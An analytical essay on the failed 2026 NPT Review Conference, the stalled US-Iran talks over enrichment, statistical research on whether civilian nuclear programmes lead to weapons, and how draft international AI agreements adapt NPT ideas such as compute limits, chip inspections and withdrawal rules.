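The NPT's parties met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, a few weeks after the ceasefire. The United States spent part of the first day objecting to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. Early drafts of the final document contained long passages on Iran's non-compliance and on the attacks on its nuclear plants. By the fourth revision, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut these to one bracketed paragraph, which included the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

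Flatoff and Kimball, citing anonymous diplomats, report that the American delegation insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks. Viet decided there was no consensus and did not put the document forward, so no state formally blocked it.

The sentence goes further than Article II, which forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons only while it is a party to the treaty. The word "never" has no such limit. The sentence would also have singled out Iran for a promise that all non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty have made, in a document that did not name the two nuclear-armed states that had just bombed Iran. Iran had reasons to refuse even if it did not want a bomb, but its refusal reassured nobody.

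The two sides mostly did not answer each other's arguments about rights. Iran wanted the conference to reaffirm a right to the full fuel cycle, while the United States pointed to Iran's safeguards violations and its surplus of highly enriched uranium. In the closing session, the American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator" that had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate said that two possessors of nuclear weapons had attacked a country that "obviously had no nuclear activity". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 440.9 kilograms of unverified highly enriched uranium.

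Iran had a stronger case on the attacks themselves. IAEA members resolved in 1985 and 1990 that an armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. Grossi went further and said nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances. The attackers could answer that a plant enriching uranium to 60 percent was not devoted to peaceful purposes, but that argument would make protection depend on the attacker's opinion of the owner's intentions. The last draft kept a general passage on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities but did not mention Iran.

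Article IV of the NPT does not forbid bombing a nuclear facility. A state that relies on its Article IV right for security is therefore relying on the UN Charter's general ban on force, and in practice on whoever is willing to enforce that ban.

### Talks without movement

The United States has changed its position on enrichment several times. In May 2025 its envoy ruled out even "1%" of an enrichment capability. By May 2026 Trump was discussing a moratorium and what would follow it, and American demands centred on a pause of 15 to 20 years. In November, reports conflicted over whether the two sides were considering an enrichment limit of 3.67 percent, the same as in the 2015 deal. A moratorium leaves open whether Iran has a right to enrich, because Iran can say it is suspending the exercise of a right without the United States having to recognise one.

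The existing stock of enriched uranium is at least as difficult an issue. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that the talks had stalled over the stock. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Diluting it inside Iran, as the June memorandum proposed, would meet that condition, but it would be easier to reverse than export. Iran would keep all the uranium-235 and would only have to enrich it again, though it would need many working centrifuges to do so.

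On 12 November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal. Later that month he said he was giving Iran a chance to act smartly. He also said that if the United States struck again, it would "certainly" hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, though he said the United States had seen no real activity there. On 1 December a Qatari official said that mediators were still in touch with both sides (*Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, The Times of Israel, 2026). The more immediate dispute was still over Hormuz, where ships were hitting mines and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

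### Calls to leave the treaty

Members of Iran's parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave the NPT in late March 2026, a month into the war. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts said that examining withdrawal, revising the defence doctrine and "establishing the necessary deterrence capabilities" had become unavoidable, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran considers leaving nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. This statement matters more than another speech in parliament because the Assembly had chosen the new supreme leader eight months earlier. But the Assembly asked officials to examine the question under his guidance, which left the decision to him.

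Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that several members of parliament, including the former foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki, want Iran to leave the treaty and turn to nuclear weapons. They argue that Iran never received the benefits the treaty promised, such as access to civilian technology. Other politicians present withdrawal mainly as an answer to American pressure, which suggests that they find the threat of leaving more useful than leaving itself.

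Iran remains a party to the treaty and still officially says it does not seek nuclear weapons. Leaving would end the safeguards agreement, but inspectors already see almost nothing except Bushehr, so Iran would gain little additional freedom. It would lose its best legal argument, that it is a treaty member whose peaceful programme others attacked, and would give Israel and the United States three months' notice of its withdrawal.

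### Did Iran go too far, or not far enough?

Some people conclude from this history that Iran brought the attacks on itself by staying so close to a bomb. Others draw the opposite lesson, that Iran suffered because it stopped before it had one.

The timing of the attacks supports the first lesson. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while it kept to the 2015 limits, and the first attack came when its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent was at its largest and growing fastest. American intelligence agencies had said three months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon, so the attackers mostly bombed a latent capability. Israel had similarly bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

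But latent capability cannot be the whole explanation for the attacks on Iran. Japan has about 1,240 significant quantities of plutonium on its territory and nobody proposes to bomb it, though it also has inspectors in every plant, an American alliance and no quarrel with Israel. Latent capability explains the second war even less well. By February 2026 Iran's known enrichment plants were in ruins and it said it had stopped enriching, so it had much less capability than eight months earlier. Either the missing stock was alarming enough by itself, or the attackers had other aims. Other aims seem likely, since the first strikes killed Iran's leader.

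Supporters of the second lesson usually point to North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons and has not been bombed. They can also cite Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and whose ruler fell in 2011 after a Western air campaign, and Iran's own experience. Iran was keeping its commitments under the 2015 deal when the United States left, and both wars began during negotiations. An Iranian official who advises more restraint therefore has trouble showing how past restraint helped the country.

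The comparison with North Korea is weaker than it looks, because the United States decided against attacking in 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test, when North Korea already had artillery within range of Seoul. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. In May 2025 India struck sites in Pakistan that housed components of its nuclear weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), and Iranian missiles hit Israel the following month. A bomb might have protected Iran from a war to kill its leaders, but probably not from sabotage or limited strikes.

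Iran would also have had to turn its latent capability into a usable weapon without being stopped. Inspectors were in its plants almost daily, and the success of the strikes suggests that Israeli intelligence knew the programme well. An attempt to build a bomb would probably have led to an earlier attack. This is the biggest gap in the second lesson, because its supporters compare Iran's actual position with that of a state that already has nuclear weapons and leave out the dangerous months it would have taken to build them.

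The one point common to both lessons is that Iran was in a bad position by June 2025. Its stock was large enough to alarm its enemies but could not deter them. Shigeru Ishiba had called Japan's latent capability a tacit deterrent, but Iran's case suggests that such a capability deters only rivals who do not think they can destroy it first.

The evidence favours the first lesson for a government that has not yet built up a large uranium stock, since Iran's stock gave its enemies a reason to attack and did not protect it. What a government should do once it has a large stock is much less clear. Giving up the material means trusting promises from Washington, which has broken them before. Iran also now has a third choice that neither lesson covers, which is to keep the uranium hidden and leave other governments uncertain about its plans. Viet told the Arms Control Association in June 2026 that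 the "growing attractiveness" of nuclear weapons was putting pressure on the treaty's norms. If other governments also conclude that inspections expose them to attack, the strikes will have reduced the IAEA's access well beyond Iran.

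## 2004–2026: what studies of many states show about civilian programmes and weapons

People study Iran and North Korea because their nuclear programmes caused widespread alarm, so the two countries are a poor guide to what civilian nuclear work usually leads to. Statistical studies try to correct for this by including the many countries whose programmes caused no alarm.

In most of these studies, the researcher treats each country in each year as one observation, notes whether it had foreign assistance, a reactor or an enrichment plant, and checks whether it was seeking a bomb soon afterwards. This requires a list of which countries sought the bomb and when. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way published a widely used one in 2004. They count a state as pursuing nuclear weapons if it took an important step towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.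 On an updated version of their list, 17 countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, when the first power reactor was connected to a grid.

### Help from other governments

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) is the best-known warning about civilian nuclear assistance. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

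His explanation is that assistance gives a government trained engineers and working laboratories. The government then expects a weapons programme to cost less and to be more likely to succeed, so a smaller threat is enough to make it start one. Wohlstetter made much the same argument in 1976, but without data on the countries that received help and did not start a weapons programme.

An agreement is a rough measure of help, though, because many lead to very little. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Four other scholars responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal a year later (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2010).

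One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had already studied a much narrower kind of help. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) examined "sensitive" assistance, which means bomb designs, large amounts of weapons material, or help with building enrichment and reprocessing plants. He found that it was an important determinant of which states acquired nuclear weapons. This is unsurprising, since a bomb design and a plant to make the material are most of what a state needs to build a bomb.

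In the data record for *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler report that even this result disappears once the analysis includes broader measures of each state's general capability. If they are right, more capable states are more likely both to attract sensitive assistance and to build bombs, and the assistance matters less than it seems. But which measures to include is partly a matter of judgment, and a state may be capable partly because of what it imported.

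### Small projects from the IAEA

In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation projects for its members, the form of help closest to what Article IV promises. They separated projects related to the fuel cycle, such as uranium prospecting, fuel fabrication and reactor design, from the larger number in medicine, farming and industry. Even the fuel-cycle projects exclude the most dangerous work, because the agency has not helped anyone with enrichment or reprocessing since 1977.

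In data from 1972 to 2000, countries with more fuel-cycle projects were more likely to have a weapons programme. A typical country with an average number of projects (0.7 at a time) had a 0.14 percent chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With about four projects, the chance was 0.75 percent, more than five times as high. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

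Brown and Kaplow knew that an interest in weapons might lead to the projects, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reasons to ask the IAEA for help in finding uranium. They therefore checked whether the projects came first. Countries with more fuel-cycle projects were somewhat more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, though the result was only marginally significant. Projects did not predict whether a state that already had a programme would continue it three years later.

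A three-year gap does not show that the assistance led to the weapons programme, since governments plan nuclear programmes over decades and can ask for help long before they make a formal decision. The sums also seem too small to have had much effect. The IAEA spent about $6.6 million on fuel-cycle projects worldwide in 2010. Pakistan is one exception, as a former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that the uranium in its weapons came from sources that IAEA projects had helped to develop. But in most countries, requests for assistance are probably more useful for spotting a possible weapons programme than for explaining why it began.

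### Counting the programmes that followed reactors

Miller asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek nuclear weapons. At least 28 countries had a power reactor in operation or under construction at some time up to 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. To compare rates of weapons pursuit, he used 6,198 country-years between 1954 and 2000. He reports the rates and the number of country-years, from which the number of weapons programmes can be calculated.

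| Power reactors in that year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17 percent |
| Under construction only | 188 | 3 | 1.6 percent |
| None | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 percent |

In one of his comparisons, Miller combines the first two rows. Countries with an energy programme then started 4 weapons programmes in 780 country-years, or 0.51 percent a year, which is two and a half times the rate for countries without an energy programme. At that lower rate, 780 country-years would have produced between one and two weapons programmes, so the difference is only two or three programmes.

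All of the excess is in the years when a country was still building its first reactor. Countries with a working reactor had more trained people and some plutonium in their used fuel, yet they started weapons programmes at a slightly lower rate than countries that had not begun building one. Argentina was the only country with a working reactor to start a weapons programme, and historians disagree about whether it wanted a bomb. This pattern fits governments that decided on reactors and weapons at around the same time better than it fits governments that were tempted by a reactor they already had, though four cases are only weak evidence.

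One of the four is Iran, where work on the Bushehr reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. When Miller controls for this, countries with an energy programme have about 1.4 times the odds of seeking weapons, compared with about 7 times for countries with a strong industrial base. The estimated effect of an energy programme is not significant in any of his nine main models, and it is slightly negative in seven. He admits that a real effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. His results rule out the old view that power stations regularly lead to bombs, but they are compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

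The evidence on whether an energy programme helps a state finish a bomb is even thinner. Four of the nine states that had an energy programme while pursuing weapons succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), or 44 percent, compared with three of the eight that had none (China, Israel and North Korea), or 38 percent. If North Korea's unfinished light-water reactors count as an energy programme, the rates become 50 and 29 percent, so most of the apparent difference can depend on how one country is classified.

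### Why reactors might hold a country back

Miller thinks that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier and politically harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. The political difficulty comes partly from the foreign attention that an energy programme attracts. He used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time if the country had an energy programme, and 52 percent of the time if it did not. The United States also imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking weapons, against 9 percent for countries without one.

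Of the American intelligence assessments of countries with nuclear energy programmes, 48 percent were overestimates, compared with 15 percent for other countries, and the share that was about right was nearly the same for both groups. Energy programmes therefore made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate. This suspicion may deter a government that is considering a secret weapons programme, but it also makes governments with nothing to hide more likely to face accusations.

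The other political difficulty is dependence on suppliers. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors used American heavy water, and its engineers had found that reactors fuelled with imported enriched uranium made more financial sense. Both came with American conditions, which made the civilian programme a reason not to build a bomb. In Taiwan in 1977, officials discussing American demands mostly concluded that they had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

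These restraints work only if suppliers are willing to cut a customer off. The United States did not threaten France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. Miller acknowledges that American influence over the reactor market has shrunk. He advises Washington not to demand the gold standard because he fears this would lose more customers to Russia.

His results also provide little evidence on the plants that governments argue about most. The restraint that Miller describes is weakest for countries that enrich their own uranium, where the technical danger is greatest.

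### Thirty-one states with fuel plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. The count includes small laboratories, which made up 40 percent of the total. Ten of the 31 countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

The ten countries that built a bomb, out of the 31 with fuel plants, were mostly ones whose governments already wanted one. Every nuclear-armed state needed such a plant to make its material, and the United States and the Soviet Union built theirs for that purpose. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, 22 of the 31 countries had at least one plant with a military role, and 21 built at least one in secret. The one-in-three ratio is therefore not the chance that a government with an openly civilian plant will later decide to build a bomb, which is the chance that matters in judging a right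 to enrich.

The other 21 countries include examples of restraint, such as Japan and the Netherlands, but also Iraq, whose programme ended because it lost a war.

One reassuring trend in the data is that the number of countries with working plants rose until the early 1970s and has stayed roughly level since. So the NPT's permission to enrich did not lead a steady stream of countries to start enriching. Cheap fuel on the world market, suppliers' restrictions and American pressure all discouraged enrichment during the same years, and the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

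### Does being close to a bomb make a state safer?

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether governments gain from hedging, using a standard record of military disputes between pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000. The record includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. A country with a fuel plant but no bomb was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute in a given year. A rival might hold back because an attack could push the country into building a bomb, or because a long war would give it time to finish one. Fuhrmann and Tkach call the evidence preliminary.

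Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different research design and found no such protection. In their results, latent capability invites pressure from other states without deterring them. The disagreement is not very surprising, because Canada and the Netherlands have had fuel plants, powerful allies and few enemies, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effect of the plants from the effect of the alliances. The bombing of Iran in 2025 and 2026 came after both studies, but it would support Mehta and Whitlark's finding.

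Latent capability may be more useful in bargaining than in defence. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a state seeking concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb needs enough capability to be taken seriously, but not so much that a promise to stop is hard to believe and Washington has less reason to make concessions. North Korea was probably close to the best level in 1994, when it had a working reactor that it could credibly offer to freeze. Iran, with a stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors cannot find, probably has too much capability.

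Vipin Narang treats hedging as one of several strategies, alongside hiding a programme, racing openly for a bomb and pursuing one with the tolerance of a powerful protector. As Miller quotes him, hedgers want to avoid "paying the costs of overt proliferation", such as sanctions. A government that hides a programme hopes to present the finished bomb before anybody can stop it. On this view, a lawful civilian programme suits a hedger but not a hider, who wants to avoid the inspectors and attention it brings.

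Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence without Arms*, argues that the ability to build nuclear weapons can give a state influence but can also provoke an attack if rivals think it will build a bomb. This position is more cautious than the 40 percent figure suggests, and it fits both Japan and Iran. Because it fits both, it is hard to prove wrong unless researchers can use it to predict which of the two a country will resemble.

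### Too few bombs to be sure

All of these studies have difficulty separating cause from correlation. States that want weapons seek civilian technology, so the two would appear together even if the technology never led a state to want weapons. Suppliers bias the data in the other direction when they refuse to sell to governments they distrust, because the most dangerous would-be buyers are then recorded as countries without assistance. Researchers cannot assign reactors to countries at random, and although they can control for rivalries, alliances and wealth, they cannot control for a leader's private intentions.

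The small number of cases makes this worse. Miller notes that scholars have reported more than thirty significant predictors of proliferation from roughly the same fifteen or twenty weapons programmes. Many of those findings must be due to chance. It is reasonable to trust the few results that hold across different lists of countries and different controls.

### What follows for permission, assistance and legitimacy

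None of these studies tests Article IV directly, and it is hard to see how one could, because nearly every country has the right and there are almost none without it for comparison. Brown and Kaplow found that ratifying the NPT made no significant difference to whether a state sought weapons, but they caution that states choose whether to join. The effect of permission alone is therefore almost impossible to measure. The best evidence is that the number of countries with fuel plants has stayed level, which suggests that most governments allowed to enrich do not.

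The evidence on assistance is better, and it suggests that the risk depends heavily on the kind of help. Power reactors seem to add little risk as long as the buyer depends on imported fuel. Help with the fuel cycle is more closely linked to weapons programmes, though surely in part because governments that already wanted weapons asked for it. This favours a narrow reading of the promise to share technology, in which suppliers sell reactors and fuel freely but do not share enrichment plants.

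The studies partly support both sides of the debate over legitimacy. A civilian programme is a poor way to hide weapons work because it attracts spies and sanctions. But South Africa, India and Pakistan all used nuclear energy to justify the fuel plants that later supplied their bombs, and the justification held long enough for them to build the weapons. None of the three belonged to the NPT at the time, so they did this without a treaty right. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only North Korea had first joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The right has more often helped states such as Japan and Iran come close to a bomb without building one, and researchers still disagree about whether this makes those states safer.

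## 2023–2026: draft AI agreements and what they promise for civilian use

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers and campaigners published several detailed proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI, many of which drew on the NPT. Governments did not write them, so they show what an agreement might say but not what any state has accepted. The NPT affirms a right to civilian nuclear technology, while these proposals mostly offer conditional access to civilian AI.

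### Why they start from the NPT

Civilian and military AI can run on the same equipment, and many researchers think the most advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The NPT appeals to people who want to limit AI because it traded restraint for access to benefits. For example, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would combine national rules for the most advanced AI with broad sharing of its benefits, and would restrict supplies to states that stay out.

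Computer chips take the place of uranium in most of these bargains. Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which very few manufacturers can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. If the few governments that host those companies agreed, they could withhold chips from a country more easily than suppliers ever withheld centrifuge parts.

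Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already set out a complete draft treaty that would ban AI systems whose training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), exceeds a set limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs. It uses the NPT as one of several precedents, which also include the chemical weapons ban.

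*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed draft. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, and the institute's researchers expect it to cause human extinction if anybody builds it with today's methods.

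### Access as a benefit

Miotti's treaty promises the least for civilian use. In Article VII, the parties agree to work in good faith so that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally". The clause doesn't mention equipment, training or information, so it promises even less than the NPT's vague "fullest possible exchange". The only rights the treaty recognises for states are to regulate AI more strictly than it requires and to withdraw.

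Belfield's proposal offers more, with an agency that would help countries with skills and computing infrastructure and, like the IAEA, both promote the technology and keep it safe. But a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified the state's regulation of the most powerful AI. Nuclear suppliers tried to make the Additional Protocol a similar condition, with limited success because buyers could often find another seller, whereas buyers of advanced chips have fewer alternatives.

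Al Ramiah and colleagues treat access to large amounts of computing power as a permission that regulators grant. Under their proposal, rules would determine who may make, sell or use advanced chips, and on what terms.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI services. Under Article VIII, research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general abilities. Only parties to the agreement could own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might help to build superintelligence. This gives countries a strong reason to join, though non-members could still rent chips in member countries over the internet.

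The permission for civilian AI use in Scher and colleagues' draft would be easier to take away than the right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV of the NPT. The NPT is almost impossible to amend, so a majority that dislikes Article IV has little chance of changing it. The draft would let an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, amend the agreement by consensus among its members. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. The head of the agreement's technical body could also tighten the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk.

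### A limit on computation

Under the NPT, much depends on the purpose of an activity, whereas the draft AI agreements rely mainly on quantity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft and Miotti's set the same upper limit.

| Operations used in training | Miotti's treaty | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
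|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ | No special rules | No approval needed |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | Developer must show that it follows safety rules | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer must show that it follows safety rules | American and Chinese inspectors must approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned unless the technical body grants an exemption |

Miotti would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it takes. His ban covers developing, possessing or using "civilian or military" systems, so a peaceful purpose would not exempt a company. By Belfield's figure, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit, so the ban, read literally, would have required its owners and users to give it up.

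Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by letting people keep existing models, including the 50 to 100 they count above the limit in mid-2025. They had little choice, because developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these models, and anybody can copy them. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations.

Their draft also has an unusual rule on intention, under which work that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under the Foster criteria, other governments need evidence of a forbidden purpose. Under this draft, exceeding the limits is enough, as the existence of a national enrichment plant would have been under the American plan of 1946.

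But the exemptions depend on purpose. The technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. A government that wanted to train a very large model would have a reason to describe it as medical, and officials would have to judge whether a system trained for medicine could do other things. The draft gives that judgment to the head of the technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

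A limit on computation also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not shrunk nearly as fast. If the computation needed keeps falling at the estimated rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could finish the smaller run in about a week but would need two years for the larger one.

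Under Miotti's draft, the parties would therefore review the thresholds at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models regularly and adjusting the limit when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict both research that makes training more efficient and the design of better AI chips. This is the most intrusive part of their plan, but without it the limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers.

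The need to revise the limits is a good argument against guaranteeing any fixed amount of computation. A state with a right to train models using 10²³ operations would have grounds in the treaty to object if the others wanted to lower the limit to 10²².

### What inspection would cost

Under Miotti's treaty, governments would report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced chips, and would negotiate later over outside investigators and an agency to check compliance. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so the ban could bind states before there were any inspectors. North Korea was similarly in the NPT for years before inspections began there.

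The agency Belfield proposes would also start with light oversight, checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then monitor chips remotely and eventually audit data centres. In one method he describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

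Scher and colleagues would require much more of each party. Within 120 days, it would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor those facilities continuously, and the technical body could rerun a declared computation to check that the owner had described it truthfully. For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing before it started.

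This is stricter than the Additional Protocol and puts the burden of proof on the chips' owner. Under this draft, the owner must switch off chips if the technical body cannot tell whether they are doing forbidden work. When the IAEA cannot verify what happened to a state's uranium, it reports this, but the state keeps the uranium.

AI developers would have more to protect from inspectors than Brazil does with its centrifuges, since their code and data are most of what a competitor would want to steal. The inspectors would also come from the two countries with the leading AI industries. The draft includes rules against copying, but these might not do much to reassure a French or Indian company. It also allows lighter physical inspection of facilities that are sensitive for national security, though according to its notes, such differences could hurt the agreement if states thought them unfair.

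### After a state leaves

Miotti's draft treaty copies the NPT's withdrawal clause almost word for word, but requires six months' notice instead of three. The draft does not say what would happen to chips or models that a withdrawing state had acquired as a party, so it has the same gap that North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT exposed in 2003.

The Secure Chips Agreement would stop a state without a certified regime from importing advanced chips, but the state would keep any it already had. Those chips would age, and the state would fall behind unless it could make its own. Some of the controls that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be built into the hardware, such as a limit on how much computation a cluster can do. This limit could keep working after a government left the agreement, if its engineers could not disable it. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough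 for remote controls, and think better ones would probably take two to five more years to develop.

Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join their agreement, build a chip industry and then leave. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but to guard against withdrawal, the whole Executive Council would have to consent to sales of chip-making equipment and would consider the risk that the buyer might leave. The council could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile enough to build superintelligence quickly after leaving.

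Leaving would not protect a state from the other members either. Article XII allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. These actions include sabotage and military attacks on data centres, as a last resort. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the agreement would not have agreed to this. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. The precedent is awkward because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards.

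### How far the comparison holds

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also software, which is hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. It changes quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

Belfield answers the point about software by arguing that training is a physical process, even if the trained model is intangible. He writes that if the trend in computing continues, the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which would be very hard to hide. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on scale, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

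His answer covers a model's development better than its later use. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, point out that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. Unlike plutonium, which goes missing when stolen and can make only a limited number of bombs, a stolen model remains on its owner's computers, and the thief can copy it without limit. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

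Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even if it doesn't supply a template, because it gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a clause without fixing its known faults, as Miotti's draft does with its withdrawal clause.

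### Who would be left behind

The political objection may be harder to answer than the technical ones. Hatz reports a warning from Emery-Xu and colleagues that a club of advanced states controlling the supply of chips could divide the world into those with AI and those without. Boudreaux and colleagues cite the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and argue that rivals will not accept as fair any proposal that locks in one country's lead.

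The outright bans are fairer than the NPT in one respect, because they apply to every party and create no class of lawful possessors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their agreement. But a freeze would still leave countries with very different numbers of chips, factories and trained people. Under the agreement's equipment rules, a poorer member could buy chips but would need American and Chinese consent to import the machines for making them, an arrangement similar to the one developing countries have with nuclear suppliers.

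Belfield's plan is more openly unequal. Besides the agency he proposes, he suggests that the United States and its allies run the largest training projects together, and he leaves agreements with their adversaries to the last stage.

Some official proposals would fund wider access to AI. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who organised France's AI summit, called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. These ideas came from a French national commission. They would give poorer countries help that donors could later reduce, rather than an enforceable claim.

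A guaranteed right would ease states' fear of exclusion more than a fund would, and might persuade more of them to join. It would also give each member legal grounds to object whenever the others wanted to tighten the limits. Article IV came out of bargaining with governments that feared being left behind, but the researchers who wrote these drafts did not have to bargain with such governments.

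## Whether a right to civilian AI would create a near-weapons capability

One argument against a right to civilian AI is that it would repeat the NPT's problem. Developers of ordinary AI use the same chips, staff and methods that they would need to build whatever an agreement forbids, and the right would protect a state that keeps them. The state could therefore get close to the forbidden system lawfully, as Japan has come close to a nuclear weapon through its civilian plutonium, and then build it before other governments had time to respond.

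### What would be forbidden?

The NPT forbids nuclear explosive devices, which are easy to recognise once built. An AI agreement could forbid military systems, models with a named dangerous ability, or any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. How close a civilian programme comes to what is forbidden depends heavily on which of these the agreement covers.

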